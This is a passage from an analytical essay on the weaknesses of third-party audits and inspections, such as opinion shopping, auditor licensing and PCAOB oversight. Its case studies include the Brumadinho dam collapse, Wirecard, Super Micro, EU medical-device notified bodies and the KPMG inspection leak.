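The plants may have changed between visits, so the table does not prove that AIB overlooked what Nestlé had seen. But Nestlé would have been selling food made with the peanuts, so it had good reason to look for contamination. The insurer had a similar interest, since it later sold the company insurance against recall costs, yet its auditor still gave the plant 91 out of 100. Evidently, an audit may not be thorough even when the party paying for it has reason to want problems found. NSF said that 91 was a low score by its standards, which an outsider could hardly have guessed. In an overall score, good marks for routine matters can also hide a fault that could kill people.

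Nestlé's findings became public only at a congressional hearing in 2009, after the outbreak. Shaikh's findings did not stop the certification in Karachi either. He recalled that when he confronted the factory's owners, they replied, "We are SA8000-certified. Whether you pass us or fail us, that's your issue." A second check can protect people who rely on the first one only if they, or someone who can withdraw the certificate, learn the result.

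### Confidentiality and disruption

Audited firms have legitimate reasons to limit access. Production records may contain trade secrets, personnel files contain private information, and interviews take workers away from their jobs. A letter asking customers to confirm what they owe may annoy them or make them worry about the company. Evaluators who want access to AI companies' internal systems meet similar objections.

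Auditors can accommodate many of these concerns without seeing less evidence. They can read sensitive documents on site without taking copies, sign confidentiality agreements, and stagger interviews so that a production line keeps running. But if a firm refuses to let an auditor enter a room or contact a customer, the auditor is less likely to discover a violation.

After McKesson, the SEC recommended that auditors name any generally accepted procedure they had omitted and explain why. It also wanted them to tell shareholders whether they had received all the information and access they needed, and to give their reasons if they left an audit unfinished. Under a similar rule, the auditors at Ali Enterprises would have had to disclose that they could not enter parts of the factory. This disclosure would have warned buyers without revealing any trade secret.

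## How disputed findings are settled

Even with full access, two competent auditors can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and an auditee can dispute a finding, sometimes correctly. Somebody has to decide whether the finding stays in the report. When the auditee hires and pays the auditor, it has an unusual advantage in the dispute because it can replace the auditor. Switching auditors to get a desired answer is called opinion shopping. Banks did this with rating agencies when they took packages of home loans from one agency to another.

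### How replacing auditors weakens a clean report

Take the invented industry used earlier, in which 200 of 1,000 firms violate the rules. Each auditor discovers 80% of violations and reports 90% of those, so it exposes 72% of the violators it checks. Now suppose that a violator can dismiss an auditor who is about to report it and try another, and that outsiders see only the last auditor's report. If the auditors judge independently, the chance that at least one of *k* auditors will sign is

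1 − 0.72ᵏ

| Auditors a firm can try | Violators with a clean report | Chance that a clean firm violates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 6.5% |
| 2 | 96 | 10.7% |
| 3 | 125 | 13.5% |
| 5 | 161 | 16.8% |

With five tries, clean reports from good auditors are about as uninformative as those from the skilled but reluctant auditor in the earlier example, where the figure was 16%. A real client would probably do even better than in the table, because it would look for a lenient successor. But a careful successor can ask the previous auditor why it left.

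Readers who know about an earlier refusal can allow for it. Suppose, as before, that auditors also wrongly fault one compliant firm in ten, so that a first auditor's clean report leaves a 7% chance of a violation. If readers learn that an earlier auditor refused to sign, the chance is

(0.2 × 0.72 × 0.28) / (0.2 × 0.72 × 0.28 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 36%

After two refusals it is about 80%. A single refusal is therefore a strong reason to look more closely, but in this example the firm is still more likely compliant than not.

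### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, an iron-ore waste dam owned by the mining company Vale collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people, or 272 counting two unborn children. Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had declared the dam stable. According to Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026), mines must submit such a declaration from a specialised auditor to Brazil's mining agency twice a year and must stop operating the dam without one.

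The main technical dispute is over the dam's factor of safety, which is the strength of the structure divided by the strength it needs to stay standing. A factor below 1 means that it should fail. TÜV SÜD's analysis gave 1.09 for undrained conditions, in which water cannot escape from the wet waste quickly enough to relieve the pressure. The waste can then liquefy, meaning that it suddenly flows like a liquid. At 1.09, the dam would fail if its real strength were about 8% below the engineers' estimate:

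1 − 1/1.09 ≈ 8%

At a factor of 1.3, the real strength would have to be about 23% below the estimate before the dam failed.

TÜV SÜD had good reason to doubt its estimate. World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019) describes problems that TÜV SÜD had recorded in its own report. The stability analysis depended on unreliable measurements of water pressure in the dam. None of the instruments that track sideways movement had been installed correctly, and some readings did not identify the instrument they came from. The analysis also indicated that if the dam liquefied, all of it would fail at once. TÜV SÜD had found much of the danger but still signed the declaration.

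The Brazilian labour inspectorate's accident report covers documents on the dam's stability by TÜV SÜD and three other engineering firms, Pimenta de Ávila, Geoconsultoria and Potamos. Vale disputed Potamos's methods. Slides presented to an inquiry by the Câmara dos Deputados, Brazil's lower house, quote a Ms Moreti, who recalled a meeting with more than 20 people from Vale and an outside expert. She described it as yet another attempt to change the firm's methods.

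The slides also quote a letter from Potamos's director, Rodrigo de Almeida Leite Barbosa, saying that TÜV SÜD's subsidiary was responsible for the dam's periodic safety review and for deciding whether to accept or reject both Potamos's work and Vale's suggestions. Potamos could object to a calculation but had no power to withhold the declaration.

Prosecutors allege that Vale repeatedly replaced auditors who refused to make false declarations. Engineering News' *Vale fired inspection firm that failed to certify dam* describes one case in which, they say, Vale replaced a reluctant firm with one willing to sign, which would be a clear example of opinion shopping.

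The allegations against TÜV SÜD are similar. Victims suing the company cite internal messages from May 2018 in which employees worried about losing contracts with Vale if they refused to certify some of its structures, according to Estado de Minas' *Caso Brumadinho* (2026). Fox News (2019) relayed a BBC report that TÜV SÜD changed its method after employees acknowledged in e-mails that the dam was unlikely to pass. Minas Gerais state prosecutors say the declaration was false.

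TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026) reports that the company maintains that the dam was stable when it signed off, that its engineers followed Brazilian rules, and that an official inspection in November 2018 found no safety problem. TÜV SÜD's chief executive, Axel Stepken, told Reuters in 2019 that nobody knew what had happened at the dam after September, such as whether heavy equipment had operated nearby. According to Insurance Journal (2019), the company's report had warned against using such equipment, and the company had stopped assessing dams.

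An expert panel retained through Vale's lawyers gave some support to both sides. It concluded that Vale and its consultants knew the water level was high and were slowly lowering it. But Vale was less aware that iron in the waste had bonded the material and made it potentially very brittle, Claims Journal (2019) reported. TÜV SÜD can argue that it did not know how suddenly the dam might fail, but this is a weak defence of accepting a safety factor of 1.09, because an engineer who knows that the measurements are poor should demand a wider margin.

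No court has yet decided whether the dam's safety factor of 1.09 was sufficient. The victims sued TÜV SÜD in Munich in 2019. The court appointed its own expert on Brazilian law in 2023 and another on dam safety in December 2025. The second expert will assess the safety factor, according to Folhapress's *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026). The court began hearing TÜV SÜD's engineers on 2 December 2026, and Último Segundo expects a ruling in 2027 on claims of more than €600 million. A ten-year time limit may bar a separate criminal complaint in Germany against a TÜV SÜD manager who allegedly knew about the dam's condition.

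### Wirecard

The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020, after the accounting firm EY had given it clean audit reports for more than a decade. Journalists at the Financial Times and short sellers had challenged its accounts long before the collapse. Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so they had a reason to exaggerate, but they also had an incentive to look for fraud that EY's fees did not provide.

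In early 2019 Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, acted against Wirecard's critics. Its order prohibited investors from opening or increasing net short positions in the company, and BaFin also filed a criminal complaint against two Financial Times journalists. The ban did not establish whether Wirecard's accounts were right. Germany had a two-tier system for checking disputed accounts. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, a separate body, examined a company's accounts first, and BaFin could take over in the second tier, according to a review of Wirecard's supervision by ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator. This system didn't uncover the fraud in time.

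Much of Wirecard's reported business supposedly came from partner companies in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines that processed card payments for it. After the Financial Times published internal documents about this business in October 2019, Wirecard's supervisory board hired another accounting firm, KPMG, for a special audit. Shortly before KPMG reported in April 2020, Wirecard announced that the audit had found no incriminating evidence. But KPMG reported that it could not confirm that the partners' revenue from 2016 to 2018 existed, because it had not received the necessary evidence, though it did not conclude that Wirecard had invented the revenue.

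EY then refused to sign the accounts for 2019. On 18 June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion was missing from trust accounts in Asia, and it was insolvent a week later. Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard* reports that all the financial documents about the trust accounts were forged and that about 50,000 shareholders lost €24 billion. EY had the same problem with forged evidence as McKesson's auditors.

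Everyone in the Wirecard criminal trial, which began in Munich in December 2022, agrees that there was a huge fraud, but they dispute who committed it. Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, says that the partner business was real and that others stole the proceeds. The judges told him in September 2026 that they had found no sign of such business, according to finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). cash.ch's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* reports that the insolvency administrator has found no trace of the money either. The court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

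Germany's audit regulator, APAS, ruled in 2023 that EY had breached its professional duties in its Wirecard audits for 2016 to 2018. Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures* reports that APAS fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from new audits of companies "of public interest", though EY could renew existing contracts. Compliance Chief 360's *EY Germany Fined Over Wirecard Audits* adds that five current and former auditors faced fines of €23,000 to €300,000. The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023) reports that APAS did not decide whether EY had acted intentionally or negligently. The decision therefore establishes that EY's audits fell short but leaves open whether EY knew the accounts were false.

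Outsiders have had to go to court to get evidence from auditors. finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2025) reports that Germany's highest civil court did not give Wirecard's insolvency administrator access to confidential material in EY's files until December 2025.

### Super Micro Computer

The most critical expert is not always right, despite what Brumadinho and Wirecard might suggest. An auditor of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, rejected its management's word, but nobody has since shown that the company's accounts were wrong.

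In July 2024, during its first audit of Super Micro Computer, EY raised concerns about the company's governance, transparency and internal controls. The board appointed a new director, Susie Giordano, to lead a special committee. According to DatacenterDynamics, the committee hired the law firm Cooley and the forensic accountants Secretariat Advisors. It gave EY its interim findings on 2 October, according to TipRanks, but EY resigned later that month.

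When EY resigned as Super Micro's auditor, it wrote that it could no longer rely on what management and the board's audit committee told it, and that it was "unwilling to be associated with" the accounts, according to Intelligize's *Split with EY the Latest Bad News for Super Micro*. Super Micro disclosed the resignation on 30 October and its shares fell 33%, ABC News reported in *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits*. EY explained why it would not vouch for the figures but did not identify any as false, which would have been harder to justify.

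Super Micro disagreed with EY and hired another auditor, BDO, on 18 November, while facing possible removal from the Nasdaq stock exchange (Gerut, 2024, *Super Micro just hired a new auditor*). Two weeks later, the special committee reported no evidence of misconduct by management or the board and concluded that the facts did not support EY's reasons for resigning (ABC News, *Super Micro's shares jump after server maker says review finds no evidence*). In February 2025, BDO signed the delayed accounts without qualification but gave an adverse opinion on the company's internal controls.

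Lawyers spent over 9,000 hours on the committee's review and forensic accountants another 2,500, and they interviewed 68 witnesses, according to *Super Micro exonerated by internal review, no financial restatements*. The committee recommended new leaders for finance, compliance and legal affairs, according to Wollman and Ford's *Super Micro finds no evidence of fraud; will replace CFO* (2024). But the board had chosen the reviewers, and nobody outside the company could make it follow their advice. The chief financial officer, whom the committee wanted replaced "immediately", was still in the job 20 months later, according to Fortune (2026).

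Later events made the committee's conclusions look less secure. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member, and two others with conspiring to smuggle servers with advanced AI chips to China. Prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and passed many of them on. They also allege that the group displayed thousands of non-working servers to deceive inspectors (STL.News, *Super Micro Faces New Shareholder Investigation*, 2026). A contractor pleaded guilty in October 2026 (Prior, Foreign Policy Journal, 2026). Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (Supermicro, 2026) describes the alleged conduct as a breach of company policies.

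The timing in the court records suggests that the alleged scheme was running during the 2024 review. The committee had examined 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone had tried to evade the rules. If one transaction in 20 had belonged to a smuggling scheme, a random sample of 11 would have missed the scheme 57% of the time, even if the reviewers recognised every bad transaction they saw:

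0.95¹¹ ≈ 57%

The committee looked mainly at possible shipments to Russia, whereas the indictment concerns China, according to National Law Review's *Super Micro’s Export Control Issues* (2026). Its finding may have been accurate for the transactions it examined and still have reassured investors too much about the others.

These charges don't prove EY right about the accounts. A company can correctly record the sale of a server that a buyer later smuggles. Supermicro (2026) announced in August that a second internal investigation had found no evidence that any current senior manager knew of the alleged scheme, or that the scheme made the published accounts unreliable. Two of the company's independent directors also led that investigation. If the prosecutors are right about Liaw, EY had more reason to distrust management than the special committee recognised, though EY may have resigned for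 unrelated reasons.

### What each safeguard would have changed

**Written reasons** let someone else check a disputed finding. TÜV SÜD wrote down many of its doubts about the dam, but the declaration form allowed only a positive or negative result, so a safety factor of 1.09 looked the same as a much safer one. BTW Media reports that a committee set up by Vale's board later found gaps in the supporting documents uploaded to the federal system. The mining agency might have noticed the problem if the form had required the safety factor, the minimum the auditor applied and an assessment of the data. Investors could read the alarming conclusion in EY's resignation letter, but they could not check a reason as vague as "information that has recently come to our attention".

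Opinion shopping is harder to hide when companies must disclose auditor changes. An American listed company must announce within four business days that its auditor has resigned or been dismissed, and must describe any recent disagreements with the auditor. The departing auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. This gives the auditor a limited right to speak despite its duty of confidentiality, and the company can answer in public. According to Longport, a broker's news feed, EY agreed with only parts of Super Micro's account.

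A similar notice to Brazil's mining agency would have been valuable if Vale did replace reluctant auditors. Moreti's account of the pressure on Potamos would have been more useful before the collapse than at an inquiry afterwards. Disclosing auditor changes would not have exposed Wirecard, which kept the same auditor for over a decade. It can also discourage a company from dismissing a bad auditor, because investors may take the dismissal as a sign of trouble.

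There is a strong case for getting a second opinion from a reviewer the auditee does not choose, but Wirecard's own board hired KPMG, and KPMG still reported that it could not verify the revenue. One reason may be that KPMG's job was to confirm particular transactions, so missing records counted against Wirecard. Super Micro's committee looked for evidence of misconduct, and missing or forged records help the auditee when a reviewer has to find such evidence. A second reviewer should therefore state which claims it confirmed, as well as whether it found wrongdoing.

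At Brumadinho, Vale was a party to the dispute and could bring more than 20 people to a meeting about the calculations. An engineer appointed by the mining agency would have had less to lose by disagreeing with Vale. The agency could have picked the engineer at random from a list, as Gujarat's regulator does with pollution auditors. The engineer could still have been wrong, especially if relying on the same faulty instruments, and so would also have needed the power to order new measurements.

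Staff inside an audit firm need protection too, because the firm can overrule an employee who objects before outsiders learn of the disagreement. Andersen reassigned Carl Bass because Enron complained, and the messages cited in the Munich case suggest that some TÜV SÜD employees were thinking about future contracts while they assessed Vale's dams. A firm could bar clients from asking it to remove a reviewer, keep written dissents in the audit file and let staff report serious safety concerns directly to the regulator. These rules do little when the whole team sincerely agrees with the client.

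An appeal body can settle a dispute that the parties cannot, if it has the expertise and power to examine the evidence itself. The Munich court has independent experts and can question TÜV SÜD's engineers, but it appointed its dam expert almost seven years after the Brumadinho collapse. An appeal at Brumadinho would have had to produce an answer within four months. BaFin acted quickly on Wirecard, but it used a ban to restrain the critics instead of testing their claims.

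An appeal procedure also needs a rule for what happens while it is undecided. If *p* is the chance that the critical auditor is right, *H* the harm from ignoring a correct warning and *C* the cost of a temporary restriction, the restriction is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *C*

Even a small chance of a collapse justified moving people out of the dam's path while engineers argued over its strength. Accounting disputes are harder, because a public warning can itself cause much of the harm before anyone knows whether it is true. Super Micro's shares fell by a third in a day and recovered only part of that loss when the special committee cleared management.

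## Licensing auditors and inspecting their work

EY held a licence to audit when it approved Wirecard's accounts, and RINA was an accredited certifier when it approved the factory in Karachi. A licence or accreditation means a recognised body has judged the auditor competent. The value of that judgement depends on whether anyone later examines the auditor's work and can stop the auditor from practising.

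Usually an overseer decides who may audit, sets the standards and inspects a sample of finished audits. It can then fine or suspend auditors whose work falls short. Suppose an audit firm carries out 800 audits a year, and inspectors examine 64 of them at random and recognise a bad audit four times in five. The chance that they catch any particular bad audit is

(64 / 800) × 0.8 = 6.4%

This is close to the 5% chance of exposure in the earlier example of a false clean report, so inspection deters a dishonest auditor only if the penalty is large. Inspectors can raise the chance of exposure by choosing the audits most likely to be bad.

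Outside finance, the overseer is often an accreditation body, which reviews an auditor's procedures and staff and watches them at work. Accreditation bodies generally charge the auditors they accredit, so they face the same client-pays problem as the auditors. If auditors can choose their accreditor, a strict one may lose business to a lenient one. An EU regulation of 2008 therefore allows each member state only one national accreditation body, which must be non-profit and may not compete with its counterparts abroad. The national bodies review one another. RINA's accreditation for factory audits came from an offshoot of the non-profit that owns the SA8000 standard, and that non-profit had an interest in more factories adopting the standard.

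### How the PCAOB inspects an auditor

Until 2002, American accounting firms reviewed each other. The profession paid for these peer reviews, and even large firms had one only every three years (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, 2019). After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that the SEC supervises. Most of its money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers, so it doesn't depend on the goodwill of the audit firms it inspects.

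A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a company listed in the United States. Registration alone is a poor guide to quality. In 2025, 863 of the 1,444 registered firms did no audits that the PCAOB oversees, according to caalley's *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (2026). The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and other active auditors at least once every three years.

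The PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* describes how inspectors review a firm's audits. They choose the audits, partly by risk and partly at random, and the firm has no say. They read the firm's working papers on the riskier parts of each audit and interview its staff. If they still suspect a fault after discussing it with the firm, they describe it in a written comment form, and the firm can reply. The PCAOB then decides whether the fault belongs in the inspection report.

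The firm can challenge the draft report with the board, then ask the SEC to review it. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the SEC may change a finding only if it is "arbitrary and capricious" or inconsistent with the law. In 2026 the PCAOB revised a published report because of an SEC decision, according to its notice (PCAOB, 2026).

Part I.A of the report lists audits in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion when it signed. Other sections of Part I cover lesser breaches of the standards and breaches of the independence rules. The report refers to clients by letter, such as "Issuer A", so investors can't tell which companies' audits were deficient.

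Part II covers weaknesses in the firm's quality control and stays secret if the firm fixes them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. This gives the firm a strong reason to fix them, but in the meantime investors rely on its audits without knowing about the weaknesses.

For serious misconduct, the PCAOB can fine auditors, suspend them or revoke their registration. It must keep disciplinary cases confidential until they end. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) reports that the SEC's chief accountant has complained that firms prolong cases for this reason.

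### What the deficiency rates measure

An inspection is usually summarized by the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports the latest figures, which the PCAOB published in August 2026.

| Audit firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
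| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The four largest firms' combined rate fell from 26% to 20% and then to 8%. Other parts of the market did much worse. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

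A deficiency means that the auditor had too little evidence to know whether the client's accounts were right, not that they were wrong. The deficiency rate therefore mainly measures the work auditors do to discover violations. It is less informative about whether they report what they find, especially if they leave awkward findings out of the file.

An inspection also differs from a backcheck because the inspectors see the auditor's papers and the client's public filings but have no direct access to the client's managers or books. If a client forged documents as skilfully as McKesson & Robbins did, the forgeries might deceive the inspectors as well as the auditor.

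The rates are also a poor estimate of the share of all audits that are deficient, because inspectors concentrate on risky ones. Small differences between firms are weak evidence that one does better audits than another. Inspectors examined 64 audits at each of the four largest firms and found three deficient at EY and eight at KPMG. If the two firms were equally good and inspectors chose audits at random, a difference at least that large would arise about one time in five.

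### Evidence that inspection changes audits

Some foreign governments did not let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, even when those auditors' clients had listed their shares in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Their clients also manipulated earnings less. Lamoreaux found no observable difference between the two groups before inspections began.

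The extra warnings might have come from nervous auditors warning too often rather than from better audits, but the fall in earnings manipulation makes that less likely. Countries that kept inspectors out may also have differed in other ways, such as how strictly they enforced their own laws, but the result held whether or not a country had its own audit regulator.

The effect seems to extend beyond the audits that inspectors might read. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies from 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but used PCAOB-registered auditors. They found that audits of these companies improved after the auditor's first inspection.

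DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, concluded that inspections prompted American auditors to fix faults in how they checked clients' internal controls. They had good reason to doubt this in advance, because doing more work may force an auditor to raise fees and reporting more weaknesses annoys clients, and both make dismissal more likely. Inspection can make strict auditing less risky for an auditor's business, but clients can still replace their auditors.

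Gipper and colleagues asked whether investors noticed. When a company announces unexpectedly good or bad earnings, its share price should move more if investors trust the figures. In a simple model, investors act on a share of the surprise equal to

*V* / (*V* + *N*)

where *V* is the variance of the company's true performance and *N* the variance of the errors in its accounts. If the two are equal, investors act on half of the surprise. If better audits cut *N* by a third, they act on 60% of it, and the price moves by a fifth more.

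The PCAOB carried out limited inspections of the largest audit firms in 2003 and began full inspections in 2004. Gipper and colleagues compared 4,289 companies whose auditors these inspections covered with 579 foreign companies that traded in the United States but had auditors the PCAOB had not yet inspected. They measured how strongly each company's share price responded, over three days, to the difference between its earnings and analysts' forecasts. After inspections began, the response grew by almost 20% relative to the comparison group. The evidence for this increase was weak after the limited inspections and stronger after the full ones.

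The cause of the effect is hard to isolate because the 2002 law changed much else at about the same time, including companies' duties to test their internal controls. But the effect was even stronger among companies exempt from having an auditor check those controls, and it was not concentrated among former clients of Arthur Andersen, the companies with the most reason to reassure investors.

Small auditors provided a cleaner test. The PCAOB took three years to inspect them all, so Gipper and colleagues could compare American companies whose auditors it had inspected with those whose auditors it had not yet inspected. The response to earnings rose here too, in a much smaller sample of 1,338 yearly observations.

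These results show that investors trusted the accounts more, but do not establish that they were right to. They also reflect the combined effect of inspections, new standards and penalties, and Gipper and colleagues did not weigh the benefits of these changes against their costs. Two of the three researchers had worked with the PCAOB as a research fellow and an adviser, though it did not fund the study. Their findings and Lamoreaux's comparison are together fairly strong evidence that public inspection improved on peer review.

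### Notified bodies for medical devices

The European Union relies on licensed private auditors for medical devices such as pacemakers and breast implants. Before selling a device that is more than low-risk, the manufacturer generally needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has assessed and reported to the European Commission. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and, for riskier devices, examines the design and clinical evidence. It then issues a certificate for up to five years and returns for regular surveillance audits. The national authority monitors the notified body and can restrict or withdraw its designation.

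The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, which may be in another member state. A certificate from the most lenient body gives access to the same market as one from the strictest, so one weak national authority can undermine the whole system.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse exposed this weakness. For years it filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, announced its visits in advance and did not discover the substitution. French inspectors found it in March 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received the company's implants. Courts have since had to decide whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. In 2012, journalists from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph invented a hip implant based on one its maker had recalled, and found some notified bodies willing to approve it.

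In 2013 the Commission told notified bodies to make unannounced visits, and experts from other countries began to join national authorities in assessing these bodies. A 2017 regulation, which took full effect in May 2021, made stricter rules binding and required every notified body to apply again.

| Weakness | Rule in the 2017 regulation |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers knew when auditors were coming | At least one unannounced visit every five years, with tests of samples |
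| One national authority could admit a weak notified body | Experts from the Commission and other member states join the assessment |
| A manufacturer could try several notified bodies | It may apply to only one at a time and must disclose earlier refusals and withdrawn applications |
| Auditors could grow too familiar with a manufacturer | A lead auditor should normally not return for more than three consecutive years |
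| Nobody outside the notified body examined its clinical judgement | An independent expert panel reviews the assessment of some high-risk devices |

The third rule would have been useful in the mining industry, where prosecutors say Vale replaced auditors who refused to approve its dams. But the regulation still lets the manufacturer choose and pay its auditor, so it depends on overseers to counteract the auditor's incentive to be lenient. One unannounced visit in five years is also infrequent for a manufacturer that can change its ingredients from week to week.

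The stricter rules also created a shortage of auditors. About 80 notified bodies operated in the early 2010s, but only about 20 had qualified under the new regulation when it took effect. Manufacturers faced long queues for certificates, and in 2023 the EU gave them until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device, to move existing products to the new system. Older certificates therefore remained in use for years after lawmakers had decided the old checks were inadequate.

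### The KPMG leak

Inspection also fails if auditors know what the inspectors will examine. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at KPMG's US firm obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. The information came partly from a former PCAOB inspector KPMG had hired and partly from a PCAOB employee who hoped to work at KPMG. In 2016, KPMG staff used a list to review bank audits the firm had already signed and improve the files before inspectors arrived.

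The scheme ended in 2017 after a KPMG partner reported it and the firm informed the authorities. In 2019 KPMG admitted the facts and paid the SEC a $50 million penalty. The settlement also covered cheating on internal training exams.

Suppose 30% of an audit firm's 800 audits were deficient when it signed them, and the firm then learns which 64 the inspectors will read. If it fixes those files in time, the inspectors will report a deficiency rate of zero. An inspection whose targets leak can therefore be worse than no inspection, because it gives investors false reassurance.

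An overseer can limit this risk by choosing late which audits to inspect and letting few employees see the full list. It can also make inspectors wait before joining a firm they have inspected, as some auditors must before joining a client. But a long wait makes it harder to recruit experienced inspectors, who know that audit firms are their most likely next employers.

### Licences that guarantee business

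The law professor Frank Partnoy argues that official recognition can destroy an auditor's incentive to do good work. In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999), he applied this argument to credit rating agencies. From 1975, SEC rules let brokers hold less capital against bonds rated highly by a "nationally recognized" agency, and other regulators adopted similar rules. Issuers then needed a recognised agency's rating even if investors thought it worthless as information, because it gave those investors a regulatory benefit. In Partnoy's view, the agencies were selling "regulatory licenses" more than information.

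This weakens the argument that reputation keeps auditors honest. By the earlier formula, if the chance of exposure is 5% and half the clients would leave after it, honesty is more profitable only if the auditor has more than 40 other clients. If clients need a licensed auditor and have few alternatives, perhaps only 2% would leave, and the auditor would need more than 1,000.

Becker and Milbourn's figures show that ratings did predict default, so it would take Partnoy's argument too far to call them just a legal formality. But he argues persuasively that the agencies could keep selling ratings after serious mistakes because the rules left issuers and investors little choice.

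Congress replaced the SEC's opaque recognition process for credit rating agencies with formal registration in 2006, and in 2010 told federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules. Issuing more licences does not by itself make ratings more accurate. Becker and Milbourn found that corporate ratings became less accurate when Fitch expanded. If a law requires an audit, even a poor auditor will have customers, so the licence has to depend on how well the auditor performs.

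### Too few firms to lose

Licensing also creates fixed costs. An audit firm needs training, record systems and specialists in the rules whether it has ten listed clients or 1,000, so large firms can spread the cost over more clients. DeFond and Lennox found in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (2011) that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing American listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and that those that left were worse on average than those that stayed. A licensing system should remove worse auditors, but its fixed costs also discourage good firms from entering.

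The four largest audit firms now audit about 80% of the American stock market by value. If one of the four audits a multinational bank and two others sell it services that its auditor is barred from providing, only the fourth is immediately free to take over the audit.

Overseers are reluctant to close a firm when clients have few alternatives. In 2005 American prosecutors settled with KPMG for $456 million over illegal tax shelters rather than take it to trial, three years after the indictment of Arthur Andersen had reduced five large firms to four. Germany's ban on EY after Wirecard let the firm keep its existing clients. An overseer can still credibly threaten to suspend individual partners or bar a firm from new work. These penalties harm the firm less than closure would, so they deter as much only if the chance of exposure is higher.

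### Political control of the overseer

An overseer that is independent of auditors can still depend on politicians. In 2025 the U.S. House of Representatives passed a provision that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate removed the provision. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, had left by July. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that she was forced out, and that the PCAOB's disciplinary actions fell to 37 in 2025 from 51. Its fines fell by half, to about $17.6 million.

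The SEC then replaced four of the PCAOB's five board members, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* (2026). It also approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, and cut the chair's pay by 52%. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in the announcement (SEC, 2026) that the fee funding the PCAOB works like a tax on companies, and that regulators must avoid burdens that outweigh the benefits to investors.

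The new board has continued to shrink and reorganise. In June 2026 it proposed dropping a rule that would have made the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close the office that represented investors (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In November it approved a 2027 budget of $350 million, about an eighth below the 2025 level (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). But it has not abandoned enforcement, and the same month it reorganised its enforcement staff into five specialised units (Bramwell 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*).

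These changes make it harder to interpret the fall in deficiency rates. George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, doubts that audits could have improved so quickly. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17% for the four largest firms, rather than 8%. The board approved these firms' reports on three dates over nine weeks, whereas it had approved the previous year's on a single day. Kramer suspects that firms persuaded the board, or less probably the SEC, to remove some of the inspectors' findings.

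Kramer admits that this is speculation. There is also evidence of a real improvement. Deficiency rates were already falling under the previous board, and EY credits a $1 billion investment in staff and technology. The four firms' combined rate had also been low before, at 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). But chance is unlikely to explain a drop from 50 deficient audits out of 255 to 20 out of 256 in one year. Comparing the draft reports with the final ones would show whether anyone removed findings. The law keeps the drafts confidential, but Kramer points out that companies can ask their own auditors for them.

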